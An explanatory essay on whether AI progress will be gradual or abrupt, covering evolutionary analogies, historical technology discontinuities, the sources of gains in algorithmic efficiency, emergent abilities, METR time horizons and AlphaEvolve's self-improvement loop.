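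In a 2021 review, Anson Ho distinguished three levels at which people compare evolution with AI: the process that searches for a mind, the mind it finds, and the effects of both. Christiano's point about selection concerns the search, comparisons of neuron numbers concern the mind, and the speed at which humans took over the world is an effect. A similarity at one level does not guarantee a similarity at another. Yudkowsky's inference is vulnerable to this objection because it uses an enormous effect to conclude that the change in the mind behind it was small but powerful. Ho thought such comparisons could show that something is plausible but were too loose to support precise forecasts.

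### Whether AI training has a similar reserve

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, uses culture to argue against the sudden jump that Soares predicted. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly all of this learning is lost when they die, and only small genetic changes carry over. A brain that makes two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time evolution takes one step. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reaches the next generation, Pope estimates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes. The figure is only illustrative because the units are hardly comparable, but it shows how much learning was lost before culture could pass it on.

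Pope thinks AI development has no such reserve. Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model, not into a search over millions of small models that they train and then delete. They usually train each new model from scratch, but with much more computing power than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together used only about 11% as much as the newest, so recovering everything they learned would gain little. Pope also argues that people became able to do so many things because culture gave them more to learn, not because of a small change to the brain. He still considers a fast takeoff possible if AI systems do AI research or gather their own training data, but denies that human evolution is evidence for it.

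Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, disputed Pope's account of the biology. Animals pass on information in many ways besides genes. Young monkeys watch older ones, and beavers inherit dams. He asked why, if passing on more information was so useful, so many species that could do it hadn't. He suspected that culture was a new evolutionary process, in which ideas competed and combined much faster than genes. Perhaps our ancestors had long been able to pass on enough information, and lacked only the first few ideas worth passing on. People's talent for learning from others could then be a result of culture rather than its cause.

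Pope answered that the other channels already carry as much as they can, so they give each generation a fixed advantage, whereas culture can carry more in every generation and so speeds up progress. Recent experiments fit this distinction fairly well. In a 2024 study by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues, none of 66 chimpanzees solved a puzzle box in three months, but after the researchers trained one animal in each of two groups, 14 others learned from them. Chimpanzees can therefore learn skills that they fail to invent, though nobody has seen them build up a technology as people have. The distinction doesn't explain why only one lineage found a channel that keeps expanding, or why farming societies later outgrew other human groups, which also had culture, unless the farmers' larger numbers made the difference.

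*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* argues that the rapid rise of civilisation must be some evidence against gradual AI, since people would surely have counted millions of years of steady progress as evidence for it. This argument is sound as long as the cause of the rise remains uncertain. If we knew that civilisation rose quickly because humans began to pass on learning that had previously been lost, and that AI had no such lost learning to recover, the speed of the rise would give us no further evidence about AI. Kulveit's criticism is therefore more damaging, because it challenges Pope's claim to know the cause.

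Others think AI does have a reserve. A commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* observed that brains learn far more efficiently than artificial networks. A large model may train on ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text), which would take about 317,000 years to read at one a second. A system that learned from that text as efficiently as a person would improve extremely fast, though the commenter did not expect developers to reach that efficiency in one step. Kulveit gave a simpler example from 2023. If a user explained something new to GPT-4, the explanation did not carry over to a new conversation. This is a little like losing what an individual has learned when it dies, except that developers can save conversations and train later models on them.

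Byrnes returned to the subject in January 2025 in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, arguing that progress needs ways to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them, and that Pope considered only the sharing. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, because they can tell which ideas make sense and reject the rest. Byrnes thought the public AI models of the time could not do this to any significant degree. They could notice a mistake within a conversation, but did not permanently correct what they knew. He argues that capabilities could jump if developers added selection and accumulation to a system that already shares ideas well, even if they had wasted no earlier learning.

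## Whether AI progress comes from many small advances or a few large ones

Technology provides a better test than human evolution of Hanson's claim that progress comes mostly in small advances. It offers many cases with dates and measurements, while human evolution is a single case that nobody can rerun.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) measures a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the years since the previous record. For example, if a record has been rising by 2 units a year and a new machine beats it by 30, the gain would have taken 15 years at the old rate. If the previous record was five years old, AI Impacts counts a jump of ten years.

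AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found that 20 had a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. In 12 trends, at least one jump was both large, meaning it equalled at least a century of progress, and robust, meaning AI Impacts judged the earlier trend clear enough to show that the new point was a real departure. On average, the large robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

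These figures probably overstate how often technology jumps. The researchers started with technologies that they or others suspected of having jumped, and AI Impacts (2019) says they had no formal selection procedure. This bias strengthens Hanson's case, because most progress came in smaller steps even in trends picked for suspected jumps.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events behind the large robust jumps. The jumps had several causes, and some involved no great invention. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. Planes had been getting faster for 16 years, but they could not compete for the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly some 1,600 miles. Early intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in speed. A missile that coasts for most of its flight has to travel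 at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do it was bound to be far faster than any plane. Grace thinks someone following rocket development could have predicted this jump.

Nuclear weapons relied on newly discovered physics and enormous spending. They increased energy per unit of weight by about as much as 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but with no clear improvement in cost. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. This was apparently because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted a small payload and poor accuracy to do it.

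The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the earlier trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. That jump equals roughly 400 years of earlier progress if one assumes ships grew at a steady or exponential rate, but only 11 to 13 years if one accepts that naval ships were already growing faster than exponentially.

Jumps were much more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size. Those 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is steadier where many people are trying to improve what is being measured, although Grace leaves that question open.

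*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa 2022) supports Christiano's point that new inventions are usually crude. The first transatlantic telegraph cable sped up short messages by more than 2,000 years' worth of progress. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed within weeks, and a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Korzekwa estimates about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong.

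AI Impacts examined two AI trends and found no jump in either equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers into the field, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

None of this measures lumpiness directly. A jump in performance can come from many small advances, as it did when planes first crossed the Atlantic. *Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, raises the same possibility for AI, and Yudkowsky illustrated that possibility with his 20 insights. Hanson could therefore be right about the size of the advances but wrong about how smoothly performance improves.

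### AlphaGo Zero and the citation test

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to nil against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky pointed out that it played better without using anything people had learned about Go. He thought this looked much more like his view of AI than Hanson's.

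Hanson answered in March 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He wrote that one very large advance in AI should hardly change anyone's estimate of how AI advances vary in size, just as one very large earthquake should hardly change the estimate for earthquakes. Two in a row would be stronger evidence for revising the estimate.

Suppose Hanson thinks that one advance in 100 is very large, Yudkowsky thinks that one in ten is, and the field has produced 200 advances. The probability of at least one very large advance is then 87% on Hanson's view and nearly 100% on Yudkowsky's, so seeing one barely favours Yudkowsky. Seeing two in a row would favour him much more strongly, because the probability of that happening somewhere in the series is about 2% on Hanson's view and 84% on Yudkowsky's. AlphaGo Zero may not have been a single advance, since it refined the self-play, neural networks and search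 of earlier versions.

Hanson also proposed a test that uses citation counts instead of famous examples. In most academic fields, a few papers receive a large share of the citations. When researchers divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the distribution is nearly the same in most fields. Hanson argued that if advances in machine learning are unusually uneven in size, citations to machine learning papers should be unusually uneven too. He predicted that they would not be, but did not analyze the data in his post.

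The result would be hard to interpret in any case. Hanson noted that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field. The best paper of the year would then get the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next or a hundred times better. Papers also attract citations partly because they already have many. It is also unclear why AI would have to be lumpier than other fields for one team to pull ahead, a question raised on Issa Rice's wiki. If progress is very lumpy in every field, a finding that machine learning is typical would not show that its advances are small.

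### What made training more efficient

More direct evidence comes from measuring how much individual advances contribute. Researchers usually express this as a reduction in the computing power needed to reach the same performance. A new method that matches an old one with a third of the computing power has a threefold gain.

Early estimates suggested steady improvement. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes Grace's 2013 comparison of chess, Go and other software, in which improvements tended to be incremental and fairly smooth. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods had made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or a doubling every eight months.

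Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the advances behind that 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more computing the models needed. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Together, all the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. Adding published estimates for improvements they could not test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

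Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation when they varied the size of the models. Before 2017, the leading language models were LSTMs, which read a text one word at a time. The Transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use, processes the words of a text in parallel during training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach the lower of two performance levels, and 29 times as much to reach the higher one. On the curves the researchers fitted, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power.

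A second change, in how developers divide computing power between model size and training data, also becomes more valuable with scale. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers to spend additional computing power mainly on larger models. DeepMind showed in 2022 that training data should grow just as fast as model size, and following the older advice wastes more computing power as the budget grows. Gundlach and colleagues extended both effects to the computing budgets of 2023. They used logarithms to calculate each change's share of the total gain, because the gains multiply.

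| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

A single change can produce years of steady gains, as the better technique did in the replicator example. The Transformer was one such change, and its benefit kept growing because developers kept buying more computing power. Anyone who compared each year's models with an LSTM would have seen rapid progress in methods, even in a year when nobody invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever larger models of one modern design gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs, but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers.

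The totals are very uncertain, because the largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two fitted exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485-fold to nearly 36,000-fold. Large LSTMs might also do better if people had spent as long tuning them as they have spent tuning Transformers. In all of these variations, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain.

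The Transformer was also a smaller advance than it appears in the table. Researchers had been adding its central mechanism, attention, to older networks since 2014. The Transformer kept attention and removed those networks' word-by-word processing. In Arthur's terms, it was a new combination of existing parts.

These measurements also suggest that cit­ation counts may be a poor guide to the size of an advance. The paper that introduced Adam, a popular method for adjusting a network's parameters, and the one that introduced the Transformer each have well over 100,000 citations. Yet Gundlach and colleagues measured less than a twofold efficiency gain from using Adam instead of an older method. Adam also makes training more stable, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

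### Other ways of dividing up the gains

Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, studied the years after the Transformer arrived. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from several years between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The combined gain was about 1.57-fold a year, or 15-fold over six years, which is again well below the product of the two. This looks much more like Hanson's picture of modest improvements that accumulate. But the models were small, and Patel and his co-author suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large ones. They also think the newer recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible.

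The remaining advances may differ more in size than they appear to. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) cites two studies that estimated gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, and both found that the gain increases with scale.

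Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capabilities more broadly by placing 179 models and 38 tests on one scale. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a plausible range from no reduction to 50-fold. To separate the effect of better methods from that of more computing power, they needed to know how much capability rises with computing power when the method stays the same. They had suitable data for only three families of four Llama models each, all made by Meta. The estimated annual reduction was fourfold using one family and 20-fold using another.

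Ho and colleagues also assumed that a method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale, though they said they lacked the data to test this. Gundlach and colleagues' results contradict that assumption. Even if we knew the exact annual rate of progress, we would not know the size of the individual advances, since a sixfold gain could come from one breakthrough or from 26 improvements of about 7% each.

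### How long the leaders stay ahead

Hanson's main concern was whether one team could get far ahead of the rest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how often the lead in AI has changed, as counted by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The lead then changed 17 times up to June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

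The count rises even when a developer replaces its own leading model. Some changes may also reflect tiny differences, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when new results arrive, which can shift older scores. The size of the gaps between models' scores is more informative. Ho and colleagues found the ten best models, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, within about 0.2 units of one another. The best score was rising by 0.55 units a year at the time, so these developers were within roughly four months of one another.

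Developers outside the leading group are only slightly further behind. Epoch AI finds that models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. It also finds that every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have followed an average of seven months later.

Hanson's prediction that no team would get far ahead has held up so far, at least among models that outsiders can test. Large advances have occurred, but they have not created lasting leads because rivals could read about them or work them out. Google's researchers published the Transformer, and OpenAI used it to build GPT-4. OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to such models was worth a tenfold increase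 in training compute, yet o1 led for just over three months. Leading developers now publish less about their methods, so the next large advance might spread more slowly.

### What uneven steps mean for the forecasts

Most advances in AI are small, as Hanson expected, but a few appear to account for most of the measured gain in efficiency. His conclusion about rival teams therefore depends more on how easily they copy one another than on the size of the advances.

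The Transformer's history fits Christiano's view fairly well. It began as a somewhat better translation system and became more valuable as companies invested in it. But progress was smooth partly by luck. If nobody had found the Transformer until 2023, and developers had spent the same sums on LSTMs, the discovery would have brought the 352-fold gain all at once. Computing budgets were growing about fourfold a year, so the jump would have equalled about four years of growth. That is well short of AI Impacts' ten-year standard. But on the scale used by Ho and colleagues, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is only about two years of progress at the recent rate. Because AI is advancing this fast, the absence of ten-year jumps offers little reassurance.

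Yudkowsky could reply that such a discovery may still be to come, and that its effect grows with every new data centre. Forethought gives a reason to doubt that it would remain undiscovered for long: more computing power makes such a method easier to notice. At today's scale, for example, even a badly built Transformer would easily beat an LSTM. But Gundlach and colleagues add that a method may look useless in small experiments, so only those who can afford large ones will discover its value.

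*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that a leap in algorithms brings limited gains until developers have enough computing power to exploit it. If so, the small team in the scenario Hanson mocked is unlikely to win. A company that already owns some of the largest data centres could gain a great deal at once and keep its lead until its rivals copied the new algorithms.

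## Whether steady improvement produces sudden new abilities

General performance may improve steadily while success at a particular task stays near zero for years and then rises quickly, a pattern that simple arithmetic is enough to produce. So a company can know how much computing power a new algorithm saves without knowing what its next model will be able to do.

### Fifty steps in a row

Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^50.

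| Reliability per step | 50-step tasks completed | Longest task completed at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 90% | 0.5% | 6 steps |
| 95% | 7.7% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 60.5% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 692 steps |

Raising the success rate per step from 80% to 90% makes almost no difference to the 50-step task, but raising it from 95% to 99% turns a model that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. The change can be gradual. If the error rate halves every year, it takes a little over three years to fall from 10% to 1%. Each halving also roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete, so steady progress in reliability makes that length grow exponentially.

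The calculation assumes that all steps are equally hard, that mistakes are independent, that the model cannot fix them, and that a partly finished task is worth nothing. Real tasks often break these assumptions. A model that is 90% reliable on each step but catches and fixes half of its mistakes does as well as one that is 95% reliable and fixes none. If a model always fails at one kind of step and never fails at any other, it completes every task without that step and no task with it, whatever its average reliability.

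### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. On one arithmetic test, GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models did so below 68 billion.

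In another test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic architecture and about three times as many parameters, later scored above chance, so this explanation, though reasonable, turned out to be unnecessary.

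Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. For example, one method of training models to follow instructions made models with up to 8 billion parameters worse and helped only much larger ones. Soon afterwards, another team got the same behaviour from models smaller than those by using a different architecture.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed many of these jumps to the way researchers had scored the answers. If a sum counts as correct only when every token is right, then

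accuracy ≈ (probability that one token is right)^(number of tokens)

This is the 50-step calculation with tokens as the steps. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that errors are not independent, but the formula produced curves much like the published ones.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (Schaeffer et al., 2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability can come from how answers are scored, using four GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy jumped with model size when the whole answer had to be right, but performance improved smoothly when the same answers were scored by the number of wrong tokens. With more test questions, even the smallest model was sometimes right. A small test can easily miss these rare successes. A model that gets each digit right 30% of the time will get a five-digit answer right about once in 400 attempts,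 so it has a 78% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues then examined claims of emergence on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these claims relied on one of two all-or-nothing measures, which counted either exact matches or cases where the model ranked the right option first. When the researchers rescored LaMDA's answers using the probability the model gave the right option, its jumps disappeared. They also produced an apparent jump in image-reconstruction networks, which improved smoothly with size, by counting only images reconstructed to within a chosen error.

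This is strong evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but it does not show that every jump is an illusion. A company that pays invoices cannot use a model that gets four digits out of five right, so exact accuracy is the appropriate measure there. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that people's judgements may have thresholds, and they do not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks, larger models gave the correct answers more probability even while their accuracy stayed near chance. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

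Researchers disagree partly about what "emergent" means. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) points out that some call an ability emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects that Wei's definition ignores what happens inside the model. Under that definition, an ability would not have counted as emergent if developers had built only large models, because nobody would have known that small ones lacked it.

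### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

Two later studies found other causes of sudden improvement. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) separated easy questions from hard ones. As models grew, they first got better at the easy questions and worse at the hard ones, and then the reverse. These trends cancelled out, so the overall score hardly moved until the models improved on both groups at once. Wu and Lo used the separate trends to predict when the overall score would rise.

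Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, studied how chance in training affects a network's abilities. They trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers, varying only the random starting parameters and the random order of the training examples. The training sums had up to 35 digits and the test sums had 40, so a network had to learn a method that also worked on longer sums. At many sizes the networks fell into two groups, one that did well on the longer sums and one that did badly.

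Developers usually train only one model of each size because large training runs are expensive. Suppose the chance of success at five increasing sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average over many runs rises in equal steps, but a single run at each size shows only a success or a failure. The first success is most likely to come at the third size, but there is a 10% chance that it comes at the first and about a 9% chance that it doesn't come until the fifth. Someone who sees one such series may mistake the size at which the first success occurs for a threshold that every model has to reach.

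The experiment also found a real threshold, at a smaller network size than the apparent one. Networks with fewer than three layers never learned to add the longer numbers. Some networks with three or more layers did, and the proportion grew gradually with size. The typical network succeeded only at a larger size.

The two groups of networks remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous measure, based on each network's worst error on any token of an answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create them. In a grammar experiment, most six-layer networks learned the correct English rule for turning statements into questions and scored 100%, but some learned a simpler, wrong rule and scored zero.

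To test larger models, the researchers replaced the final layers of an existing language model with random values and retrained 80 copies on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When the questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the copies failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into a group that learned the format and a group that didn't, and above 20% all of them learned it. A model three times as large learned it consistently at 10%.

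These results show that an ability can appear suddenly in a single model even though the odds of success change gradually. It is unclear how far the results apply to the largest models, because resetting the last layers changes a model much less than retraining it from the beginning, and nobody can afford to train a leading model 80 times.

### Three measures of recent progress

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model. Another Epoch AI analysis, which starts in 2021, finds that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024. Globaia explains that the index uses an arbitrary scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

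METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Length here means the estimated time a person would take, and most of the tasks are in software. METR (2026) estimated in January that time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. When METR adopted a larger set of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

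The longest horizons are the least certain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had few failures from which to estimate a limit. METR said in May 2026 on its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

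METR's figures also provide a check on the 50-step calculation. If mistakes were equally likely at every step, the tasks a model completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 at the 50% level and about 70 minutes at the 80% level, roughly a tenth as long. The estimates are rough, but they suggest that the model's failures are concentrated in certain tasks rather than spread evenly over every hour of work.

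Equal multiples of the time horizon may not be equally hard to reach. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Among tasks that took people between two and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved steadily could seem to progress quickly through the first range and slow down in the second.

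In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

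In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such measures exaggerate progress on real work. He reports that the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. This evidence is useful because the tasks come from people's actual jobs. But employees may give better models harder or less clearly defined work, which would make progress look slower than it was.

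The third measure, ARC-AGI-3, is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the model has to work out. People can solve all of them. In the ARC Prize Foundation's March 2026 paper introducing the test, as revised in April, the best model scored 0.5%. The foundation reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, using its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles. On the same day, the same Astra model scored 99.9%, 37 points higher, with a different harness that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context.

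### Why averages look smooth

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a standard formula to relate a model's general ability to its results on single questions:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

The number a measures how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose ability rises by exactly one unit a year and five tests have difficulties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, each with an a of 2.

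| Year (equal to ability) | Easiest test | Middle test | Hardest test | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 0.03% | 13% |
| 2 | 88% | 12% | 0.2% | 30% |
| 3 | 98% | 50% | 2% | 50% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 88% | 12% | 70% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 98% | 50% | 87% |

The average score on the five tests rises by 17 to 20 points every year, but the score on each test goes from 12% to 88% in two years. The average is smooth because scores rise quickly at different times on different tests. If all five tests were equally difficult, the average would rise as steeply as the score on any one of them. The mix of easy and hard tests in Epoch AI's index smooths it in much the same way, although the index is not a simple average.

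Improvement looks especially abrupt on tests with a floor. On the hardest test, two years of improvement raise the score from 0.03% to 2%, which most people would read as no progress. Developers also tend to introduce new tests that current models fail, so scores on new tests often start near the floor.

However, a floor does not seem to explain the whole rise on ARC-AGI-3. The table compares scores on that test with scores on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI evaluated Astra in September, and it scored 167 on the index.

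| Model | Release in 2026 | Epoch AI's index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 155.0 | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 161.6 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

On the kind of curve Epoch AI uses, each additional index point should multiply the odds of success by the same amount. The odds rose about 86-fold between the first two models but only about fourfold between the last two, despite similar gains on the index. Extending the later pace backwards would give Claude Opus 4.6 a score of about 8%. Developers may have started training models for this kind of puzzle after the test came out, or the newer models may have gained an ability that the index barely measures. Three models are too few to tell which explanation is right, especially since the index scores are uncertain by several points and the ARC score may not behave like a simple success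 rate.

### What can be forecast

Epoch AI's recent trend has predicted general performance fairly well. A line fitted to record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 gives an index score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% range of 162.0 to 170.8. Astra's score of 167 is within that range, although revisions to the index make the comparison approximate.

The trend can change, though. Extending the line for non-reasoning models from September 2024 would have given a best score of about 145 two years later, more than 20 points too low. In its April report, Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast on three measures. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which tests unusual machine-learning problems and gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The first three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers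 can check answers automatically and train models on the results, so the acceleration may not extend to other kinds of work.

Even an accurate forecast of the index gives little information about which abilities a new model will have. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes 37 tests that models must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, and GPT-5.5 did so on four. Astra also did much better on problems that take several steps in sequence. Tests miss early progress when scores are near zero and further progress when scores are near the maximum. So many of Astra's scores were near the maximum that the researchers could only roughly estimate how long a task it could handle without writing out its reasoning.

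Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation works for tasks that AI can already do to some extent, but not for those it cannot do at all. He points to a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do, which omits programming, mathematics and image generation. For tasks AI cannot yet do, he prefers to reason from the human brain and the process that produced it. He assumes that evolution used at most about 10^45 computing operations to find the brain's learning algorithm, while people had used between 10^26 and 10^30 in total by 2025. If every tenfold increase between those totals and 10^45 is equally likely to be enough, a thousandfold increase by 2030 gives about a 20% chance of finding an algorithm as good. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm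 with more computing power. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the chances are equal across at least fifteen tenfold increases, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The estimate is also for human-level AI as a whole, so it is of little use for predicting which ability will arrive next.

The biologists who watched bacteria evolve to eat citrate found signs of preparation only after the ability had appeared. AI developers can look for such signs earlier by checking whether a model is giving the right answer more probability while its accuracy is still zero. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Charlie Snell and others in which training models specifically on a task sometimes brought out an ability at a smaller model size than usual. Developers can use both methods to detect that an ability is close, but only if someone has already thought of the task and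 written a test for it.

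## What changes when AI systems search for their own improvements

Bacteria can change how they evolve, but only crudely. Several of Lenski's twelve populations lost part of their ability to repair DNA and began to mutate far more often. None could aim a mutation at a problem or alter the daily routine that determined which cells survived. AI developers, by contrast, now use language models to write code, run experiments and help build the next models. If better AI speeds up AI research, each small improvement could make the next one come sooner. Some programs already do this on a small scale, using literal variation and selection.

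### A language model that supplies the mutations

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer programs in a repeated loop. The user first supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that scores each version.

1. It picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
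2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes a change to the parent's code.
4. The system makes the change and runs the test, often starting with easy cases so that bad versions fail early.
5. Promising versions go into the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later paper on AlphaEvolve, compares the loop to natural selection, with the language model supplying mutations and the test acting as the fitness function. But the variation is directed, because the model bases its changes on which earlier programs did well. Better-directed changes greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small language models and needed millions of attempts, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. In tests that removed or replaced parts of AlphaEvolve, its results improved with better language models.

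AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) using 48 multiplications when the entries are complex numbers. The school method takes 64, and Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49. The saving compounds for larger matrices, because each entry can itself be a block of numbers. For matrices with 1,024 rows, the method applies at five levels, so it takes about 10% fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

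Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. At Google, it improved the scheduling of work in data centres. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had also sped up the training of its own source of mutations, Google's Gemini language models. One change made a matrix operation 23% faster on average, but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%.

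The method works only where a computer can score the answer, which rules out problems that need experiments by hand. Even in mathematics, writing the test can take most of the effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

Nobody outside Google could use AlphaEvolve when the computer scientist Ernest Davis reviewed it, but other groups soon built their own versions. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. This fits Hanson's expectation that rivals copy one another's advances.

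### An agent that edits its own code

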